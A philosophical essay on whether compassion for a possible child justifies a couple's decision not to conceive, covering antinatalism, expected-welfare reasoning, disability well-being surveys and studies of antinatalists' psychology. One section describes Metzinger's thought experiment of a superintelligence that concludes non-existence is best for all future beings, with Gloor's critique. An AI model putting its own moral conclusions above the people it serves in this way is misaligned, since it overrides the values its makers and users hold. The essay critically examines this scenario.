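People with inherited illnesses sometimes speak similarly about children they have decided not to have. *Qualitative exploration of the lived experience of adults* reports interviews with people who have primary mitochondrial disease, which impairs the way cells produce energy. One woman's doctor had advised her not to have children because of the stress on her body, but she gave a different reason: "I didn't want to do that to my child." Another felt guilty for passing the disease on to her son.

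The second woman feels for a son who exists, but the first woman has no child, so it is hard to say whom she has spared. If compassion is concern for someone because they suffer, the first woman's compassion may seem to have no object.

But people often respond to what would happen if they acted. A man who has had three glasses of wine might imagine running somebody over and decide to take a taxi. He has no particular pedestrian in mind, and because he takes the taxi, there never is a victim. His horror still fits what he was about to risk. Titus, who gave up his plan to murder his rival, also felt compassion for suffering that never happened, though his rival, unlike the vegan's chickens, existed.

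The couple's compassion can be fitting in the same way. It is a response to what would be true if they conceived a child who had the illness. On Piller's view, they don't do the child any good by not conceiving, because nothing can be good for a child who never exists. It is more accurate to say that they avoid doing something that somebody would have had cause to complain about. Häyry writes of giving possible children "the gift of nonexistence", but nobody could receive it. He seems aware of the difficulty, since he prefers to discuss the parents' duties and warns against talking as if the child already existed.

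Compassion for a child's pain can also be appropriate without being a reason not to have had her. Suppose the couple had a daughter with the illness who suffered a great deal but was glad to be alive. Anyone who knew her would feel compassion for her on her bad days, but wouldn't wish, for her sake, that her parents had stayed childless. So compassion for a possible child supports not having her only if her life would be bad as a whole, or if the risk of such a life is too high.

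### Why compassion should outweigh joy

If the couple can feel compassion for a child who would be ill, they can also feel sympathetic joy (pleasure in another person's happiness) for a child who would be well. A healthy child is three times as likely as an ill one. They therefore need a reason to base their decision on compassion rather than sympathetic joy.

Schopenhauer gave happiness no weight of its own because he thought it was only relief from suffering. A more common view is that suffering is more urgent. Most people would help a man in pain before they made a contented man slightly happier. This shows that suffering deserves more weight than happiness, but it doesn't justify ignoring happiness altogether. Parents take their daughter to the playground even though she may well graze her knee, because they think her enjoyment is worth the risk.

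Piller's point about complaints is more useful to the couple. If they have a child whose life is terrible, she can complain, but a happy child they never had can't, which explains why they don't owe it to anyone to conceive. But if happiness counted for nothing even when people did conceive, any risk of a terrible life would be too great, and nobody should have children. More plausibly, a child's likely happiness can make a risk acceptable without creating a duty to take it, just as the pleasures of climbing can justify its dangers without obliging anyone to climb.

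But a climber chooses the danger for herself, and a child can't. Häyry imagines inheriting a sealed box that probably contains jewellery but may contain explosives. You could keep it shut, or give it to a stranger who can't help opening it and who will be injured for life if it contains explosives. He admits that it may be reasonable to give the box to a stranger in desperate need, but a possible child doesn't need anything. The example gives the couple a good reason to be more careful with a child's life than with their own, though it doesn't show how much more careful they should be.

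### One chance in four

The couple's decision depends on how bad the illness is as well as how likely. Suppose that not conceiving has a value of 0 for the child and that a healthy life has a value of 10. Their child has a three-in-four chance of being healthy, so the expected welfare of conceiving is:

(¾ × 10) + (¼ × the value of a life with the illness)

The table shows this calculation for four possible values. The third column gives the result for someone who thinks a bad life should count three times as much as an equally good one. The last column shows what the couple would do if they followed maximin and considered no other dangers.

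| Value of a life with the illness | Expected welfare | Expected welfare if bad lives count triple | Choice under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | Conceive |
| −10 | 5 | 0 | Don't conceive |
| −30 | 0 | −15 | Don't conceive |
| −50 | −5 | −30 | Don't conceive |

If good and bad count equally, conceiving has a positive expected value unless a life with the illness is at least three times as bad as a healthy life is good. The numbers are invented, and the couple can't easily find the true ones, since even people who try hard to imagine a life with a serious illness may misjudge it. But if one of them wants to go ahead and the other doesn't, they can use the arithmetic to identify what they disagree about, which may be the illness or how much more a bad life should count than a good one.

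Under maximin, the size of the risk doesn't matter, so the choices in the last column would be the same if it were 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 4. Häyry's original rule would forbid conceiving even in the first row, because any healthy child may be unlucky in some other way. His later advice is more helpful to the couple. He would ask them what sort of life they think is too bad to risk, and whether they would accept a risk that was "reasonably probable". He thinks only bold people ignore risks of this size.

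Expected welfare has a different drawback. If people ought to do whatever has the highest expected welfare, the couple would act wrongly by not conceiving whenever the total was positive, and any healthy couple might act wrongly by stopping at two children. Few people believe this. Without the requirement to create as much welfare as possible, the couple may refuse the risk in every row of the table without wronging anybody. It is harder to say whether they may take the risk, but in the last row they probably shouldn't.

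Suppose a clinic now offered the couple sperm from a donor who doesn't carry the gene, so that their child could not inherit two faulty copies. If their compassion was about the illness, it would give them no reason to refuse, though they might have other reasons. Benatar would still advise them not to have a child, as would Häyry on his 2004 view. So the couple can decide as they did without being antinatalists.

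Their compassion plays a different part in the decision under each of the main theories. Kant would set the feeling aside and ask whether everyone could follow their rule of not conceiving when the risk of a painful illness is as high as 1 in 4. Everyone could, since the human race would continue. Schopenhauer would find moral worth in the decision if the child's suffering moved them, but not if they only dreaded having to watch it. Neither test shows whether the risk is too high.

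Hume and Smith would tell the prospective parents to look at the decision as an impartial person would, and so to consider also the healthy child they might have had and the grandparents who hope for one. On Kauppinen's version of this view, resentment matters as well. A child with the illness could resent her parents, but a healthy child they never conceived couldn't. This favours caution, though her resentment might be unmerited if they had taken a reasonable risk.

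Nussbaum and the defenders of the perceptual theory would call the couple's compassion accurate if the illness is serious. But compassion doesn't reflect how likely the illness is, and the couple might feel much the same if the risk were 1 in 400. Brady would say that once they know what the children on the ward go through, their compassion adds nothing to the case. Bloom would tell them to keep their concern but calculate the risk.

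Parfit and Nagel would add that a couple with the same genes but no compassion would have the same reason not to conceive. Williams would agree only if that couple could come to care about the child by reasoning soundly from what they already cared about, as most people who want to be parents surely could. If compassion created the reason, the couple without it would have less reason to worry about an equally painful illness, which is hard to believe.

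### Metzinger's benevolent machine

The couple might wish for an adviser who knew exactly what such lives were like and had no personal stake in the outcome. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines one, a superintelligence that surpasses human beings in every kind of thinking, including moral thinking. It is kind and fully respects people's interests and the values they gave it.

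The machine studies conscious creatures and finds that their lives contain far more suffering and frustration than they can see. Humans miss this because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias". Evolution has made them do almost anything to go on living, whether or not this is good for them. The machine also notices that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and it concludes from people's own moral views that they value preventing suffering more than creating happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet.

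Metzinger offers this scenario to show that a wiser and kinder mind than ours could become antinatalist for purely ethical reasons, not as a prediction. He suggests that compassion "may actually be a very high form of intelligence". He also says that antinatalists generally want to persuade people to stop having children, not to kill anyone.

Metzinger's machine doesn't need Benatar's asymmetry, because it believes that nearly all lives are bad on balance. Metzinger admits that this may be false, or that meditation, drugs or changes to the brain could make it false. If it is false, the remark that nobody suffers from not existing proves little, since nobody enjoys not existing either. If most lives are good, a compassionate machine that also cared about happiness might encourage people to have children.

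Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, doubts that the scenario is fully specified. He thinks there is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so its makers would first have to decide what they meant by "ethics". If the machine learned people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that they were biased towards existing, because nearly everyone chooses to go on living. If it tried to work out what better-informed and more consistent people would want, it would find many ways to make their values consistent, and its makers would have to tell it how to choose. They would also have to decide whether only happiness and suffering matter, or people's goals as well.

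Gloor has some sympathy for Metzinger's conclusion. He thinks the idea of existence bias has some merit, and that there are many reasons to care more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness. But he says people have to make these judgements before the machine can help them. Metzinger can't easily disagree, since he denies that there are any moral facts for the machine to discover. On his own account, it only works out what follows from the moral intuitions people already have.

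Hume would have recognised the problem with relying on the machine's advice. The couple could learn from it how often children with the illness wake in pain and how many are glad to be alive, and they would have good reason to take these facts into account. But if its makers had trained it to count only suffering, its advice would be not to conceive even if neither of them carried the gene.

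## How well people judge whether a life would be worth starting

A couple who both carry a recessive gene for a serious illness can try to learn what life with the illness is like by imagining it, watching children with it, or asking people who have it. The answers may differ a great deal, because healthy people often think life with a serious condition is worse than those who have it say it is.

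### What people with disabilities report

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. Both the satisfied and the dissatisfied explained their answers in terms of the balance between body, mind and spirit, and how well they got on with the people around them. So a serious disability doesn't rule out a good life, but nearly half of this group rated theirs lower.

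Locked-in syndrome is a harder test. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves people awake and able to think but almost completely paralysed. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to answer questions about their lives. Ninety-one replied, but only 65 gave usable answers about their happiness. Of those, 47 (72%) said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Unhappiness was more common among those who were anxious, had become locked in more recently or had not recovered any speech.

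The figure of 72% leaves out 103 of the people invited. The true share could be anywhere from 28%, if none of them were happy, to 89%, if all of them were. The people who replied may have been unusually fortunate. According to Medical Xpress' *'Locked-in' patients happier than thought* (2011), two-thirds of them had a partner and lived at home, and 70% were religious. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died soon after the stroke. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, put the death rate in the first four months at 87% when the cause is vascular.

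Some other answers were less cheerful. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* notes that only 21% of Bruno's respondents spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their social lives. Only 7% wished for euthanasia, but 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped. This answer is hard to interpret, because a contented person might refuse resuscitation for fear of further brain damage. It may also be unstable, since two-thirds of the people in Rousseau's survey, which used the same association's contacts, wanted resuscitation.

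Rousseau and colleagues wrote to 197 people in 2007 and received 67 replies. In 2013 they wrote to those 67 again, and 39 replied. Thirty people rated their quality of life both times, and 21 of them gave the same rating or a higher one in 2013. Eleven of the 39 had clearly become more ill or disabled, but they rated their lives about as highly as the others did. These results suggest that contentment can last, though they come from a small part of the original list. Caregivers helped some patients fill in the form, which may have made it harder for them to complain.

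Outsiders can also fail to notice suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 people reported pain, and most of those 25 had not told the clinical staff. Yet Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, conclude from earlier studies that these patients' quality of life is better than caregivers and relatives assume. A visitor might therefore think a patient's life is worse than it is and still not know that he is in pain.

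These studies are an imperfect guide for the couple, whose child would have the illness from birth. A man who has a stroke at forty may want to go on living because he loves his wife and wants to see his daughter grow up. Benatar distinguishes a life worth continuing from a life worth starting, and thinks we should set a higher standard for starting one. A film can be too poor to be worth going to see but not poor enough to walk out of. The distinction doesn't show how high the standard should be, but it means that even if people are glad to go on living, that doesn't settle whether their parents should have taken the risk.

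### The objection to compassionate screening

Many prospective parents use genetic tests to avoid having a child with a disability, and some say they do so for the child's sake. Disability scholars have objected that this can express a false and insulting judgement. Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist, argued that people who want a baby but reject a particular one because of a test result are letting a single trait stand for a whole person. If their reason is that nobody with the trait could have a good life, many people who have it would disagree. Asch and others worried that such decisions make disabled people less welcome, and that society will do less to help them if it sees their births as avoidable.

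The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that a decision expresses a judgement only if nobody could sensibly make the decision without accepting that judgement. Parents may avoid having a disabled child because they already have three children and no money, or because they doubt their own patience. They needn't think that a disabled person's life is worth less. Similarly, a woman who takes folic acid to reduce the risk of spina bifida doesn't insult people who have it.

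Asch could answer that folic acid protects a child the woman will have anyway, whereas screening leads her to have a different child or none. Buchanan's reply also works better for parents who are thinking about money than for those who act from compassion. People who say they want to spare a child a terrible life are making a judgement about that life, so they can't defend themselves by saying that their decision expresses no judgement. They have to show that the judgement is reasonable.

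It may be. The couple needn't believe that every life with the illness is bad. They need only believe that the risk of a very bad one is too high, and many people with the illness might agree. Studies of paralysis don't tell the couple much about an illness whose main effect is pain. But they should find out how much of the suffering comes from the illness itself. If children with it are miserable mainly because their schools exclude them or their doctors undertreat the pain, other people could prevent much of that misery, and the ward the couple visited may have given them a poor idea of their own child's life.

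### Whether people overrate their own lives

Benatar would not find the disability paradox reassuring, because he thinks everyone's life is worse than it seems to the person living it. He therefore expects cheerful answers from healthy and disabled people alike. *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs* (Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford, 2022) explains that he cites psychological research suggesting that people discount past suffering when they judge how well their lives are going. He adds that people get used to misfortune and compare themselves with others who are no better off. He thinks healthy people are too cheerful about their own lives, rather than too gloomy about locked-in syndrome, because they overlook the hunger, tiredness, aches and irritation that fill an ordinary day.

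People probably do remember their lives too favourably and so rate them too highly, but an accurate rating could still be positive. Most drivers may overestimate how well they drive, but it doesn't follow that most of them are dangerous.

Metzinger describes an existence bias, a drive to go on living whether or not it is good for us, which he considers more basic than optimism. He mentions the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that we predict our own continued existence and then act to make the prediction come true. He also discusses Bruno Contestabile's suggestion that no possible world contains more happiness than suffering, and that it seems otherwise only because the will to survive distorts our view. Metzinger thinks that without this distortion, suffering would count for more than it does in surveys of well-being.

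However, people can want to stay alive without thinking that life is pleasant. A prisoner in a labour camp may struggle to survive each day while knowing that he is wretched. Evolution would favour creatures that try to stay alive, but they could do this without being mistaken about how they feel. So Metzinger needs separate evidence that the will to live makes people misreport their feelings.

### Adaptation or self-deception

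Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs at thirty. A year later she rates her life 3 out of 10, and at forty she rates it 7. She may have adapted and now feel better, or she may feel much the same and have persuaded herself that this is what happiness is like.

Psychologists use the term "response shift" for a change in how people rate their own lives. Rousseau and colleagues describe three kinds. The woman might recalibrate her scale, so that a day she once rated 3 now gets a 7. She might reorder her priorities and care more about her friends and less about climbing. Or she might change her idea of what a good life is. Recalibration would make her two ratings impossible to compare, but a change of priorities can be a real improvement, since she now gets more of what she cares about.

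To reduce the problem, Rousseau and colleagues asked patients to rate their lives between −5, for the worst period they remembered from before the illness, and +5, for the best. In 2013 the median rating was 3. Fixing the ends of the scale makes it harder for patients to change what a rating means, although their memories of the best and worst periods may also change. Patients who had suicidal thoughts gave lower ratings than the rest, so the ratings seem to reflect how people feel.

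Another method is to ask people about their current mood, which leaves them less opportunity to improve it in memory. Researchers could prompt the woman to report her mood several times a day for a week. If she called her life happy but reported misery most of the time, self-deception would be a better explanation than adaptation. Mostly cheerful reports would favor adaptation.

A sceptic could say that people also deceive themselves about how they feel from moment to moment. We could check this by looking at whether the woman sleeps well, what her family notices when she thinks nobody is watching, and how much she would give up for a cure. But if a sceptic dismisses every sign of happiness as bias, no evidence could change his mind, and he has no better access to her feelings than she does.

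Disabled people are sometimes sceptical too. The Reeve Foundation's *The Disability Paradox Explained* discusses a film whose presenter has brittle bone disease and struggles with depression. He doubts that other disabled people are as happy as they say. They might be hiding their misery to avoid being judged, in which case an anonymous survey might reveal it. Or they might never have known anything better, like Nussbaum's undernourished woman in India, who may really feel content without realising how much she is missing. This mistake matters less for an illness that mainly causes pain, because a child who wakes in pain most nights doesn't need a comparison to know that it is bad.

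### Who agrees with antinatalism

The people making the forecast may also be biased. Critics of antinatalism often suspect that only someone depressed could think life so bad, and Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, looked for a link between depression and antinatalist views. He paid Americans 30 cents each to fill in an online survey and excluded 82 of the 276 because they couldn't summarise what they had read. The other 194 rated their agreement with four statements: a longer and a shorter version of Benatar's asymmetry argument, the claim that having children is wrong because humans do so much harm, and the weaker claim that people who expect their child to have a miserable life shouldn't have one.

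People with more symptoms of depression agreed more with the antinatalist statements overall (a correlation of 0.54), as did people who scored higher on psychopathy (0.62) and on Machiavellianism, a cynical willingness to manipulate others (0.49). The correlation with narcissism was weaker and disappeared when Schönegger surveyed 99 of the same people again about two months later. He also asked participants to choose between gambles, some for money and some for extra years of life for a sick person. Those who avoided risk were no more likely to agree with the statements, which is surprising if antinatalism is a form of caution, as Häyry thinks.

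These are large correlations for a psychological survey, but they don't show what causes what. Schönegger acknowledges that people's opinions about having children may affect their personalities, and that his questionnaires may partly measure the same thing, a negative attitude to life. His participants were members of the public, and probably few of them had thought much about antinatalism before.

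Meehan and colleagues gave 448 Americans the same four statements and more detailed personality tests. Psychopathic meanness, which includes cruelty and contempt for others, correlated at 0.41 with agreeing that it is wrong to have children because only those who exist can suffer. It correlated at only 0.05 with the statement about parents who expect a miserable child, which was the most popular of the four and the closest to the couple's own reasoning. So the link with unpleasant personalities barely applies to people who avoid having a child because they expect that particular child to suffer.

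Later studies have made the link with depression look weaker too. *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* points out that earlier researchers had used untested questions. On a tested scale, people who were less satisfied with their lives agreed somewhat more with antinatalism (a correlation of −0.20). The correlation between antinatalism and sharing other people's feelings was only −0.08, but that measures empathy rather than compassion, so antinatalists may or may not be unusually compassionate. *Exploring Psychopathology in Antinatalist and Childfree Individuals*, a study of 492 British adults without children, found no sign that antinatalists were more distressed than the others. But only 35 of the participants were antinatalists, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

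### Fear of a damaged world

*The Causes and Role of Antinatalism in Poland* (Karuga, Szmyd and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of 1,240 people. The researchers counted 472 of them (38%) as antinatalists, by which they meant people who had no children and didn't want any. That would include someone who would rather travel than raise a family, even if she was happy that other people had babies. The researchers recruited through social media, and the survey's title mentioned climate change, depression and anxiety, so it may have attracted people who were worried about them.

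Overall, people who wanted no children didn't differ from the others in depression, anxiety or stress. Among women, however, those who wanted no children had a typical depression score of 12, compared with 8 for the rest, and were more anxious and more afraid of congenital disease. Of the people who wanted no children, 61% thought environmental problems were an important reason not to have any, compared with just over a third of the others. But the two groups reported similar levels of fear that their own children would live on a ruined planet.

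A person may avoid having children out of concern that climate change would harm the child, or that having the child would worsen climate change. Only the first concern is compassion for the child. Saliez, Brohez and colleagues (2025), in *The mediating role of concerns for the child*, measured the two separately in 1,260 childless adults, nearly all of them in Belgium and most of them young women. People who worried more about the environment had more of both concerns, and people with more of either concern wanted fewer children. Concern for the child seemed to matter more in one of the researchers' four comparisons, and the other three showed no reliable difference.

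The two concerns often went together, and the researchers asked about everything at once, so the survey can't show whether fear for a child reduces the wish to have one. Someone who never wanted children may cite climate change because it seems a respectable reason. The survey also can't show whether the fear is well founded. A Belgian woman who pictures her daughter in a famine may be much less accurate than one who expects hotter summers and higher food prices.

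### Where an opinion comes from

Even if every antinatalist were depressed, Benatar's argument could still be sound. Woolfe (2020), in *On Antinatalism and Depression*, says that dismissing it for this reason attacks the person or the origin of the belief instead of the claim. Piller's objection to the asymmetry is a better reply because it identifies a mistake in the argument and doesn't depend on Benatar's mood.

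A person's mood matters more when her own impression is the evidence. If a depressed man says that most lives are miserable because they seem that way to him, we have some reason to discount his judgment, as long as depression makes people unreliable about such things. Woolfe thinks depression may instead make them more reliable. He cites depressive realism, the hypothesis that depressed people see the world more accurately. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which people press a button and judge how much it controls a light. Depressed people were less likely to exaggerate their control.

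As Schönegger notes, these effects are generally small, and depressed people also tend to remember events as worse than they were. Nobody can check whether a life is worth starting the way an experimenter can check whether the button controls the light. Depressive realism is therefore a weak reason to trust the depressed man's opinion, and he may think differently when he recovers.

Häyry, in *Must Antinatalists Be Pessimists?*, argues that antinatalists needn't make gloomy forecasts at all. He accepts that a couple's child will probably have a good life, but points out that the child may have children, who may have children in turn. If each descendant has an independent chance *p* of a horrible life, the chance that at least one of *n* descendants will have one is:

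1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each descendant has a 1 in 100 risk of a terrible life, the chance that at least one will have such a life is 63% for a hundred descendants and over 99% for five hundred. The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to wonderful lives, so it can't show that the family line would be bad on the whole. The descendants will also make their own decisions, perhaps with better medicine.

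The urge to have children may bias people's judgment about whether a life is worth starting, just as a depressed person's gloom may. Evolution would favour people who wanted children whether or not the children had good lives. Schönegger describes an argument by the philosopher Gerald Harrison that the common intuition that having children is fine deserves less trust than the opposite intuition, because biology can explain the common one more easily. Social pressure may add to the bias. In three studies reported in *Evidence of a negative bias toward people who are childfree by choice* (2025), people viewed those who chose not to have children more negatively than they viewed parents.

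If evolution would have made us approve of having children even if most lives were bad, our approval is poor evidence that lives are good, but this doesn't show that they are bad. Many parents also have better grounds than an urge for thinking their child's life would be worth starting. They may have watched their nieces and nephews grow up, and know that they can offer a child a safe home.

The couple could be biased in either direction. They may remember the one adult with the illness who told them she loved her life if they long for a baby, or only the hospital ward if they are frightened. They could ask several adults with the illness what an ordinary week is like and whether they would take the same risk with a child of their own. They should also talk to parents whose children died of it, since those children can't describe their own lives.
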